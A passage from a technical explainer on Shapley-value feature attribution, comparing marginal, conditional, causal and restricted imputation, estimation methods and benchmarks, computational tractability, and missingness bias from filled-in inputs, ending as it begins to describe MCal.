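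| Income raises savings | 0.30, 0 | 0.30, 0 |
| A third factor raises both | 0.30, 0 | 0.21, 0.09 |
| Each raises the other | 0.21, 0.09 | 0.21, 0.09 |

Marginal imputation gives 0.30 and 0 in every row, and conditional imputation gives 0.21 and 0.09. Causal values match one or the other depending on whether savings affect income. (The last row follows the way Heskes and colleagues model mutual influence.)

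They also split each score into a direct effect, which comes from replacing the input itself, and an indirect effect, which comes from the resulting change in the hidden inputs. Here the 0.09 for savings is entirely indirect. Marginal imputation can capture only direct effects. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Marginal scores explain the prediction for a 13°C day the same way in autumn and winter, though 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

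They appeal to norm theory, a psychological account of explanation in which people compare an event with what they consider normal. Covert and colleagues cite the same theory to support conditional imputation, because that method gives likely alternatives more weight. As further support, they cite evidence that people who imagine a different outcome tend to change whatever was surprising. Norm theory doesn't specify whether "normal" should follow correlations or causes, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two proposals.

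Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep conditional imputation but change the order in which inputs become visible, usually averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If savings raise income, savings always come first and get the full increase from 0.5 to 0.68, while income gets the remaining 0.12. The method therefore no longer guarantees that inputs with identical effects on F receive identical scores.

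In a model of census incomes, the researchers put age, sex, native country and race before eight other inputs, including marital status and occupation. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helped predict the later inputs. They also reversed the order to test for discrimination. If a college considers it fair for applicants' choice of department to affect admission, the department becomes visible first, so the score for sex measures only what the department doesn't account for.

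Knowing the order also solves the problem of the duplicated column, because a column known to be a consequence of the other always comes second and adds nothing. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes the scores' heavy dependence on the analyst's causal knowledge as a serious limitation. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, both inputs score ¼. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the scores become 0 and ½, even though the first input has no effect on the second.

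The asymmetric method also can't distinguish two inputs that affect each other from two that share a cause, as the last two rows of the table show. Causal values can, but they require the analyst to know which case applies. The analyst can't learn this from the data alone, since all four rows fit the same data. Causal values also assume that the applicant's real savings and the savings field change together, which is false if an applicant lies on the form.

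To measure how informative an input is about an outcome, *cc-Shapley* (2026) observes that input and sets the others by intervention. This also requires a causal model, except in special cases, such as when the other inputs affect neither the outcome nor the input of interest.

### Excluding impossible combinations

Two other methods keep the intervention on the software's inputs but discard records that couldn't be real. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap, which defines

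F(x_S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z],

where Z is the region of inputs that the analyst considers realistic. In the simplest case, we fill in the hidden inputs from whole rows, throw away every completed record outside Z and average the model's output over the rest. In practice, a second model judges which records belong in Z. Changes to f outside Z can't affect the scores, so a developer can't use them to hide a dependence.

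The method avoids a flaw in an earlier proposal, which multiplies f by the probability density of each record so that unlikely records count for less. Taufiq and colleagues give the example of two independent, normally distributed inputs and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels f, so the product depends only on x₂. x₁ therefore gets a score of zero, even though it is the only input the model uses.

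ManifoldShap's scores depend on where we draw the boundary of Z. If Z contains all four combinations of income and savings, savings score 0, as with marginal imputation. Suppose we exclude the two combinations that each describe only 10% of applicants. High savings then imply high income, so F from savings alone rises to 0.8, and income and savings score 0.15 each. That is more credit for the unused input than the 0.09 from conditional imputation, which still counts the minority with high savings and a low income. Restricting the records can therefore bring back the credit for unused inputs that Janzing and colleagues wanted to avoid.

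*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) replaces the estimated region with rules from the database that the records came from. In the paper's example, a table of loan applicants contains both age and life stage, and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. For a rejected applicant aged 35, ordinary SHAP gave life stage the largest score of any input, 0.23. To compute that score, it had run the model on people who were 35 and "older", a stage that the database reserves for higher ages. RelShap fills in "middle" whenever age 35 is visible. Life stage then scored 0, and age became the most important input.

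The zero isn't guaranteed. Age determines life stage but not the reverse, so if life stage becomes visible before age, it can still change F by ruling out some ages.

Lee and colleagues tested four methods on a model whose output depends only on age for every real record. When age and life stage contradict each other, the model adds a term based on life stage. The table shows how often each method ran the model on such a contradictory pair.

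| Method | Contradictory combinations |
|---|---|
| Marginal imputation (Kernel SHAP) | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional imputation | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

Only RelShap gave age the larger score in every case, however large the added term was. Conditional imputation and ManifoldShap avoided nearly all contradictions, but some remained because both methods relied on estimates. The test favours RelShap because the only inputs that could mislead a method were those that broke a rule RelShap had been given.

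RelShap also assumes that its rules are correct. It takes some from the database's design and finds others by searching the data. In a small table, a pattern can hold by coincidence, so the user is supposed to check the list of rules. Strict rules also don't cover tendencies. No rule forbids high savings with a low income, so for the lender's score RelShap would give the same 0.30 and 0 as marginal imputation. Lee and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people find its explanations more helpful.

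### Two claims to be the standard

Researchers writing in 2026 still disagree about whether the conditional or the marginal version is standard. Olsen and Christensen wrote in February that the conditional version "has become standard in Shapley value-based explainability", and left the marginal version out of their study. Whitehouse and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated October, write that the marginal view "has proven dominant". They point out that the most popular software uses it and that Lundberg himself later recommended it.

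Supporters of conditional values and supporters of marginal values may have different readers in mind. Methods papers on dependent inputs often start from the conditional definition. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating conditional values, warns that marginal values mislead when inputs depend strongly on each other. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses conditional values throughout, arguing that the alternatives put too much weight on the model's algebra. The SHAP software, however, calculates marginal values by default.

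The names of these methods are also used inconsistently. "Interventional Shapley values" usually means marginal imputation, following Janzing and colleagues, but Taufiq and colleagues use the term for a broader family that includes the causal values of Heskes and colleagues. "SHAP values" can mean either of the two main versions. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on assumptions and ask authors to state them. In the lending example, a reader who sees only the label "SHAP values" can't tell whether a score of 0 for savings means that the model ignores savings or that savings carry no information about its output.

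## Estimating the expected prediction given the visible inputs

For the lender's score, 0.2 + 0.6 × income, we found the conditional prediction from high savings, 0.68, by counting applicants. Counting fails on longer forms. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, and if the form asks for exact savings, perhaps nobody else has £8,214. With no matching records to average, we have to estimate

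F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

from people who are only similar. Frye and colleagues set out two ways to do this. We can model the distribution of the hidden inputs, draw values from it and average f's outputs, or we can train a second model to predict f's output directly from the visible inputs.

### Sampling the hidden inputs

If z₁, …, z_K are draws of the hidden inputs given the visible ones, the estimate is

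(1/K) · [f(x_S, z₁) + … + f(x_S, z_K)].

Taking more draws reduces random error, but not the error caused by drawing from the wrong distribution. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to approximate the right distribution.

The simplest method weights each training record by how close its visible values are to the applicant's, then takes the hidden values from the closest records, for example those that make up 95% of the total weight. As more inputs become visible, fewer records are close on all of them. A looser definition of "close" brings in more records but weakens the link between visible and hidden inputs. If every record counts as close, the method becomes marginal imputation.

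Another option is to assume that the inputs follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. The hidden inputs given the visible ones are then also normal, with mean

μ_H + Σ_HS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S),

where μ contains the average of each input and Σ their variances and covariances. Suppose two inputs each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If the visible one is 2, the hidden one has a mean of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8.

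Incomes aren't normally distributed, because a few people earn far more than the rest. A Gaussian copula handles this by replacing each value with the normal value of the same rank, so the median income becomes 0. It draws the hidden inputs on that scale and converts them back. This preserves each column's actual distribution and assumes only that the dependence between columns is Gaussian. Both methods require categories to be coded as numbers first.

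Conditional inference trees can handle categorical inputs. For each set S of visible inputs, the algorithm splits the training records into groups by those inputs, using statistical tests to choose splits that are related to the hidden inputs. It then draws hidden values from the applicant's group. Each set needs its own tree, so there are 2^d − 2 trees for d inputs, excluding the empty and complete sets.

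*Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) replaces all these trees with one neural network, VAEAC. During training, the network receives records with some inputs hidden and learns to reconstruct those inputs through a random intermediate code. Because the code is random, the network can produce many different completions of the same record, whichever inputs are visible.

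These methods all run f only after the draws are complete, so an analyst can reuse the draws to explain several models trained on the same data. But each explanation requires many runs of f. With eight inputs, 254 subsets hide some but not all of the inputs, so explaining 250 cases with 250 draws per subset takes 250 × 250 × 254 = 15,875,000 runs.

### Regressing the output on the visible inputs

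The second approach trains a regression model on pairs consisting of a record's visible inputs and f's output for the complete record. It runs f only once per training record. It works because the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean. Write m for F(x_S). For any guess c,

E[(f(X) − c)² | X_S = x_S] = E[(f(X) − m)² | X_S = x_S] + (m − c)².

Expanding the left side also gives a cross term, 2(m − c) · E[f(X) − m | X_S = x_S], but this is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, so the error is smallest when c = m.

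Measures of error other than squared error can give a different best guess. Among applicants with high savings, 80% score 0.8 and 20% score 0.2. The best guess under squared error is the mean, 0.68, but under absolute error it is the median, 0.8.

We can train either a separate regression for each subset, which again means 2^d − 2 models, or a single surrogate for all subsets. Most regression models need a fixed number of inputs, so Olsen and colleagues give the surrogate 2d numbers. An applicant with high savings and a hidden income becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The first two numbers are the values of income and savings, with 0 in place of the hidden one. The last two flag which inputs are hidden, which is necessary because a low income is also coded as 0.

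Listing 1,000 records under every mask takes 254,000 rows for eight inputs and 65,534,000 for sixteen. Neural networks can avoid such large tables by drawing a new random mask each time they process a record. In the version by Olsen and colleagues, each input has a 50% chance of being hidden, and the network also trains on the opposite mask. The mask probabilities determine how often the network trains on each subset, but they don't change what it should predict for a given subset, as long as the network is flexible enough.

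A surrogate has uses other than computing Shapley values. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) uses one to estimate how much accuracy a regression of the kind insurers use would lose without a given input. It also uses the surrogate to plot how the average prediction changes with one input while the others vary with it as they do in the data. The standard version of this plot ignores dependence between inputs.

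### Why the masks must be random

A surrogate receives both the visible values and the mask, so squared error leads it to

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, mask = S].

If we choose masks independently of the data, the mask gives no information about the hidden values, so the average the surrogate learns equals F(x_S). If the choice of mask depends on the hidden values, the surrogate learns a different average.

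Suppose the training procedure hides 30% of high incomes and 60% of low ones. Out of every 50 applicants with high savings, 40 have a high income and 10 a low one, so the procedure hides the incomes of 12 high earners and 6 low earners. The average score of these 18 is (12 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2)/18 = 0.6, so the surrogate learns 0.6 instead of 0.68, and more training data would not correct the error. This bias can arise if an analyst uses gaps in real application forms as masks, because people with low incomes may be more likely to leave the field blank.

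The extra condition can also be dropped if the probability of choosing S depends only on the values in S, so full independence isn't necessary. Oosterhuis and colleagues derived the same requirement for selectors that don't leak. But independence is easier to guarantee, since a random number generator can choose the masks.

### Surrogates and predictors trained with hidden inputs

We could also train a model on the actual outcomes, such as whether each applicant repaid, instead of on f's outputs, while hiding inputs at random. The model estimates E[Y | X_S = x_S], where Y is the outcome. This expectation equals F(x_S) for every subset only if f gives the true average outcome for every complete record.

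Suppose applicants with high savings and a low income repay half the time, although their score from the lender is 0.2. With only high savings visible, a surrogate for f should still return 0.68, but a model trained on repayments should return 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. The 0.74 is a better forecast of repayment, but it doesn't describe the lender's score.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, train predictors on outcomes in this way so that the predictors keep working when an input is unavailable, such as a scan that a clinic can't perform. During training, they replace random inputs with fixed placeholders. They prove that predicting with a placeholder is equivalent to predicting from the remaining inputs alone if the masks are independent of both the inputs and the outcome, and the placeholder never occurs as a real value. The second condition lets the network recognise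 the placeholder without flags.

They recommend −1 as the placeholder for an input scaled from 0 to 1, and an extra class for a categorical input. For images, placeholders outside the normal range made training unstable, so they use a completely blank or average image, which is very unlikely to occur in the data. In a simulation with nine inputs, up to three of them missing, the method's predictions were closer to the best possible ones than those of a network that filled gaps with averages. Unusual placeholders generally worked better than average values, which is consistent with the proof.

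If the lender used a model trained this way, the same network could supply both f and F without a surrogate. It would also satisfy the full-information condition automatically, which a separately trained surrogate may not. But this doesn't help explain an existing model trained without hidden inputs.

### A test that needs no ground truth

On real data, nobody knows the true F, so we can't measure an estimate's error directly. Frye and colleagues proposed comparing the estimate F̂(x_S) with f(x), which we do know, and averaging the squared gap over test cases and subsets. By the same argument as before,

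average of (f − F̂)² = average of (f − F)² + average of (F − F̂)².

The first term on the right is the same for every estimator, so the estimator with the smallest gap is also the closest to the true F.

In the lending example with only high savings visible, f(x) is 0.8 for 80% of applicants and 0.2 for the rest. An estimate of 0.68 has an average squared gap of

0.8 × (0.8 − 0.68)² + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.68)² = 0.0576,

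while an estimate of 0.5 has a gap of 0.09. The difference, 0.0324, is exactly (0.68 − 0.5)².

Even the perfect estimate has a gap of 0.0576, because savings don't determine income. On real data we don't know this minimum, so the test can rank estimators but can't show how close the best one is to the truth. It also measures errors in F rather than in the Shapley values, where errors for different subsets may cancel out. In simulations where Olsen and colleagues could calculate both kinds of error, the two gave very similar rankings of the methods.

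The test can't show whether the conditional mean was the right target. It measures how well a method predicts f(x) from the visible inputs, and the conditional mean is by definition the best such prediction, so using the test to argue for conditional imputation would be circular. Marginal imputation scores worse on this test, but the 0.5 it returns here is correct if the question is about setting the software's inputs.

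When a sampling method averages B draws from the correct distribution, randomness in the draws raises the expected squared gap by 1/B of its minimum, or 5% with 20 draws and 0.4% with 250. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) removes this bias by splitting the draws into two halves with averages a and b, and replacing the squared gap with (f − a)(f − b). The halves are independent, so their random errors cancel out on average.

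### How the estimators compare

Olsen and colleagues first compared the methods on simulated data, where they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. Each record had eight normally distributed inputs. The correlation between neighbouring inputs was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and weaker between inputs further apart. They used 1,000 records for training and explained 250 predictions. The models ranged from a plain linear formula to curves with interactions.

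The Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, which is no surprise because the data really were Gaussian. When the researchers repeated the experiments with skewed data from another distribution, the Gaussian method did worse and VAEAC came second only to a method that assumed the correct distribution. Marginal imputation did well with independent inputs but was often the worst method at high correlations. (These experiments treat the conditional values as the truth, so they don't show that marginal values are wrong for other purposes.)

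Separate regressions generally did better than surrogates, and they improved relative to the other methods as the correlation rose. Their accuracy depended on whether they could represent f. Separate linear regressions worked best for a linear model with correlated inputs but did poorly when the model included interactions. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up flexible functions of weighted sums of the inputs, handled interactions much better. The researchers tuned the regression methods but not the sampling methods, which gave the regressions some advantage.

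The methods also spend their time differently. The table shows processor times for one of the models with interactions:

| Method | Training | Explaining 250 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sampling | under 0.1 s | 37 min |
| Conditional inference trees | 3 s | 14 min |
| VAEAC | 56 s | 38 min |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1 min 39 s | under 1 s |
| Separate random forests | 59 min | 5 s |
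| Neural surrogate | 7 h 32 min | 2 s |

Most of the sampling time went on running f. These runs took about 35 minutes, while the same number took only 3 seconds for a linear model. A company that explains every decision may prefer to train once, while someone with only a few cases to explain may prefer to sample.

Olsen and Christensen added a newer option, TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts the outputs for new rows without adjusting its weights. To estimate F for a subset, they gave it only the visible columns. This made it practical to use deep learning to fit a separate regression for each subset, which had previously taken too long.

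In the same kind of simulation, TabPFN did better than the other regression methods, but the Gaussian methods still did better than TabPFN. The researchers also reused four real datasets from the earlier study, one of them in two versions. The table gives the average squared gap. Lower is better, but values can only be compared within a column. The TabPFN figures are for a version also trained on real tables.

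| Method | Abalone, 7 inputs | Abalone, 8 inputs | Diabetes, 10 inputs | Red wine, 11 inputs | Census, 14 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal imputation | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian sampling | 1.349 | – | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
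| Separate CatBoost | 1.190 | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Neural surrogate | 1.169 | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.136 | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

Marginal imputation has a very large gap on the abalone data, where the sizes and weights of the shellfish have an average correlation of 0.89. On the census data, where the numerical inputs are almost uncorrelated, the neural surrogate did worse than marginal imputation. A poor estimate of the conditional mean can therefore be less accurate than one that ignores the dependence between inputs.

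The best regression was often similar to the model being explained. The wine model was a random forest, and the census model used CatBoost, which is also based on decision trees. In both cases, regressions of the same kind gave the best estimates. The diabetes model was linear, and separate linear regressions took two seconds and scored 0.126, almost matching TabPFN's 0.125.

TabPFN had the smallest gap on the first three datasets. Olsen and Christensen describe it as only marginally worse than the best method on the others, which is fair for the census data but not for the wine data. Random forests achieved a gap of 0.071 on the wine data, so the minimum possible gap is at most that, and at least 0.058 of TabPFN's 0.129 is error. TabPFN improved on marginal imputation by only about a fifth as much as random forests did.

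TabPFN was much faster than some of its rivals. On the abalone data with eight inputs, it took about 4 minutes. VAEAC took almost 12 hours, but projection pursuit also took under 4 minutes. On the census data, TabPFN took three days, compared with 35 days of processor time for CatBoost. These times are only roughly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the others ran on ordinary processors. Three days is still a long time to explain 162 predictions, and most of that time is due to the 16,382 subsets.

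Using TabPFN as a single surrogate worked less well. When the researchers gave it complete training records as examples and marked only the hidden inputs of a new record as missing, the gap on the seven-input abalone data was about 6. They suspect this is because the tables TabPFN was trained on rarely had entire columns missing. Hiding inputs in the examples as well reduced the gap to about 1.2. But the versions they tested accept only about 50,000 example rows, which leaves roughly three per subset for the census data.

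Olsen and colleagues recommend marginal imputation when the inputs are almost independent, because it is then simple and accurate. They recommend a Gaussian or similar method when its assumptions roughly fit the data. Otherwise, they suggest VAEAC, conditional trees, or separate regressions of the same type as f. The software described in *shapr* offers many of these methods, so an analyst can compare their squared gaps before choosing one.

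### How certain are the estimates?

An estimated Shapley value usually comes without a margin of error. Gnasso provides confidence intervals for a related score that measures an input's importance across the whole population, but not for an individual applicant's explanation. The score is the average reduction in the squared gap between f and F when the input becomes visible, with subsets weighted as in the Shapley formula.

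For a linear model with five independent inputs and 500 records, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of repeated simulations. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, their intervals contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time, and larger samples didn't fix this. Assuming the wrong kind of dependence also lowered the rates for the affected inputs, to 80% and 88%. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends either giving the correlated group a single score or estimating the error by repeated resampling.

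Another simulation used the model f = 2x₁ + x₃, with a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and x₂. Revealing x₂ before x₁ reduces the average squared gap by (2 × 0.8)² = 2.56, and revealing it after x₁ doesn't reduce the gap at all. The conditional importance of x₂ is the average of these, 1.28, even though the model ignores x₂. Its marginal importance is 0. The conditional intervals for x₂ excluded zero in all 60 repetitions, and the marginal ones did so in only 5%, about the expected rate of false alarms. Both results are statistically sound, so confidence intervals can't tell us which importance to report. The conditional intervals were also too narrow, covering the true values for x₁ and x₂ only 77% and 70% of the time. They are therefore least reliable when inputs are strongly correlated, which is also when the choice between conditional and marginal importance matters most.

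### When exact computation is possible

If we assume a distribution for the inputs, we may be able to calculate the Shapley values exactly instead of estimating them. The number of subsets doubles with every extra input, so the question is whether the calculation can still run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that for independent inputs, calculating the Shapley values is essentially no harder than calculating the average of f. For inputs with two possible values, let p_j be the probability that input j has the same value as in the case we are explaining, and let v_k be the sum of F over all sets of k visible inputs. Then for any positive number z,

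v₀ + v₁z + … + v_d z^d = (1 + z)^d · E_z[f],

where E_z[f] is the average of f after changing each p_j to (p_j + z)/(1 + z). Calculating the right side for d + 1 values of z gives enough equations to find every v_k without listing the subsets. Repeating this with input i fixed at each of its two values gives the sums we need for its Shapley value.

We can check the formula on the lender's approval rule with independent inputs, each high for half of the applicants. F is ¼ with neither input visible, ½ with only one visible and 1 with both, so the left side is ¼ + z + z². On the right, the probability that both inputs are high becomes [(½ + z)/(1 + z)]². Multiplying by (1 + z)² gives (½ + z)², which also expands to ¼ + z + z².

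The average of f is easy to calculate for linear regression, decision trees, and ensembles that add the outputs of many trees. Each record follows exactly one path through a tree, so we can multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, calculating the average is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a wide class of problems. An efficient method would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

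Dependence between inputs can make Shapley values hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns one of its inputs, much like the lender's score, and a distribution in which all other inputs depend only on that one. Any single conditional average is easy to calculate, but deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard because the value combines so many of these averages. Computing exact Shapley values is also #P-hard when the recorded data are used as the distribution, even though one pass through the table gives F for any one subset.

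Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extend the analysis to other filling rules. The table combines results from both papers, using the recorded data as the distribution for the marginal and conditional values:

| Model | Fixed baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
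| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Trees whose outputs are added | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Trees that vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Sigmoid neural network | hard | hard | hard |

Marginal Shapley values are easier to compute than conditional ones partly because they are averages of baseline values, as Merrick and Taly showed. With 1,000 records, we can average the results of 1,000 baseline calculations, each fast for a tree. Marzouk and colleagues prove that marginal values stay tractable for these models even under hidden Markov models, a broad family of distributions in which a chain of unobserved states generates the inputs.

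These results concern worst cases as the number of inputs grows. They don't rule out good approximations, and with eight inputs a computer can go through all 254 subsets. Even an exact calculation depends on the distribution we assumed. If that distribution links income and savings incorrectly, the Shapley values will be wrong.

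## When filled-in inputs are unlike the training data

Much explanation software hides inputs by blacking out part of a photograph or replacing a word with a placeholder, then runs f on the result. This is simpler than estimating the distribution of the hidden inputs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out different parts of a photograph of a flatworm. Whichever part they hid, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changed its classification from flatworm to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling".

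Losing sight of part of a flatworm is a reason to be less sure that it is one, but not a reason to expect a crossword. The black squares themselves look like a crossword. The change in output therefore combines two effects:

f(x) − f(x_S, r) = [f(x) − F(x_S)] + [F(x_S) − f(x_S, r)],

where r is the filling and F(x_S) is the average output over realistic completions of the picture. Suppose the probability of "flatworm" is 0.9 for the full picture, 0.7 on average over realistic completions, and 0.1 with black squares. Of the total drop of 0.8, the loss of information accounts for 0.2. The other 0.6 is a response to the filling.

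Filled-in text and tables can also be unlike the training data. A placeholder word may never have occurred in training, and marginal imputation can pair an age of 30 with a pensioner's date of birth. Neither the invariance condition nor the full-information condition rules out such replacements.

### Measuring the shift

Jain and colleagues call the systematic effect of the filling missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on filled and on clean inputs. If class c makes up a share p_c of the predictions on clean inputs and q_c on filled ones, the bias is

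Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a model splits clean images 50/50 between two classes but the filled versions 90/10, the bias is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The measure doesn't need correct labels, but it can miss real errors. If hiding patches changes as many predictions from cat to dog as from dog to cat, the class frequencies stay the same and the bias is zero. The measure can also count good predictions as biased. The lender's approval rule accepts 40% of applicants, so the best guess about an unknown applicant is "refused". Guessing this every time gives a bias of ln(1/0.6), about 0.51 nats.

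### Removing pixels and retraining

A common way to test an attribution method is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy might fall just because the altered images were unlike the training images.

They showed how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

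Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ranking methods on three image collections, and also tried keeping the top pixels instead of removing them. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

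A simulation with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, shows the effect of retraining. The researchers ranked the informative inputs last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked inputs, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative inputs.

On the photographs, Integrated Gradients and two other basic gradient methods did worse than a random ranking, although they had appeared to work when the model wasn't retrained. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did far better. One averages the squares of the gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

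Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the rankings. If two inputs carry the same information and the original model uses only one, a new network can switch to the other, and accuracy stays high even though the ranking was right. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which can differ from what the original model used. (The new network may also read the class from the shape of the removed area, as Rong and colleagues later showed.)

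### Replacing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of hiding tokens from text classifiers:

- replacing them with a placeholder;
- deleting them and closing the gap;
- setting their numerical representations to zero;
- blocking the network's attention to them;
- filling in plausible words from a language model and averaging the predictions.

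They trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and the logical relation between two sentences. They then hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using the same tokens for every method, so differences in accuracy had to come from the replacement. The placeholder and blocked attention worked best. Accuracy with zeros was up to 10.45 points lower than with the best method, and accuracy with plausible words was regularly more than 10 points lower.

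The poor result for plausible words is surprising because they should produce the most natural sentences. Hase and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for how familiar an input is to the model, but a familiar input can still lower accuracy. For example, if a language model completes "The film was …" with "terrible", the sentence is ordinary but may mislead the classifier. The placeholders also appeared in BERT's and RoBERTa's pretraining inputs, which may have given the placeholder method an advantage.

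One remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training example, with the same label but most of its tokens hidden. This raised accuracy on filled inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the hiding methods. It lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

The retrained models often scored worse on standard tests of explanations. One such test removes the words an explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. For explanations found by random search, the fall was up to 24.16 points smaller after Counterfactual Training. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. A high score on an ordinary model can therefore reflect the model's instability on unfamiliar inputs.

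### Dropping patches from an image

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides filters across the image and needs a complete rectangle of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so we can hide a patch by leaving out its token, without filling anything in.

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs of 196 patches each. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and removed them from the input for ViT-S. When half of the patches were hidden at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread across the classes. ResNet-50 also changed many of its predictions when the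 least salient patches were hidden first. With a quarter of the picture black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new one was usually related to the original, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

In a second collection, they hid the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still reported the same other objects. ResNet-50's answers changed more often than ViT-S's.

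The bias also affected LIME. The researchers used LIME to explain each ResNet-50 prediction eight times, with a different fill colour each time. The top-ranked patches for any two colours overlapped little more than random selections would. The researchers then tested the explanations by hiding the top-ranked patches. ResNet-50's predictions changed about equally fast whether the ranking came from its own explanations, from those of a copy trained with another random seed, from those of ViT-S or from chance. ViT-S's predictions changed fastest when the ranking came from its own explanations. Training ResNet-50 with half of the image patches blacked out made its own explanations distinguishable from the others too, while similar training barely changed ViT-S.

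Dropping tokens explains only part of ViT-S's advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of dropping them, ViT-S had more bias than with dropping, but still much less than ResNet-50. Other colours and random noise affected ResNet-50 about as much as black did. Blurring caused less bias, but it also hid less, since people could still roughly recognise fully blurred photographs.

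Stable predictions aren't always a good sign. If the hidden patches contained all the evidence for a class, the model's confidence in that class should fall.

### What each remedy explains

Another remedy for images is to fill the hidden region with realistic content from a generative model, as FIDO-CA does. Suppose we hide a dog's head but leave its body visible. A good generator will usually paint another dog's head, so the probability of "dog" will hardly change. That is the correct result given the visible part, because the body already indicates a dog. But someone testing whether the model uses the head could wrongly conclude that it doesn't. Filling the region with only grass would change the output much more, partly because headless dogs are also unlike the training data.

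The remedies differ in what they cost and in whether they still explain the original model:

| Remedy | Main cost | Does it explain the original model? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic infill | many runs of a generator and of f | yes, but the generator's errors also affect the result |
| Training on masked inputs | a new training run | no, unless the new model replaces the original |
| Architecture that drops inputs | often a change of model | yes, if the model in use already has it |
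| Correcting the outputs | outputs for clean and filled inputs | partly: f stays the same, but its outputs change |

Hase and colleagues intend people to use the retrained model itself. As with *Knockout*, this doesn't help explain a model already in use.

### Correcting the outputs

MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose, leaves the model's weights untouched and corrects only its outputs. It works as follows:

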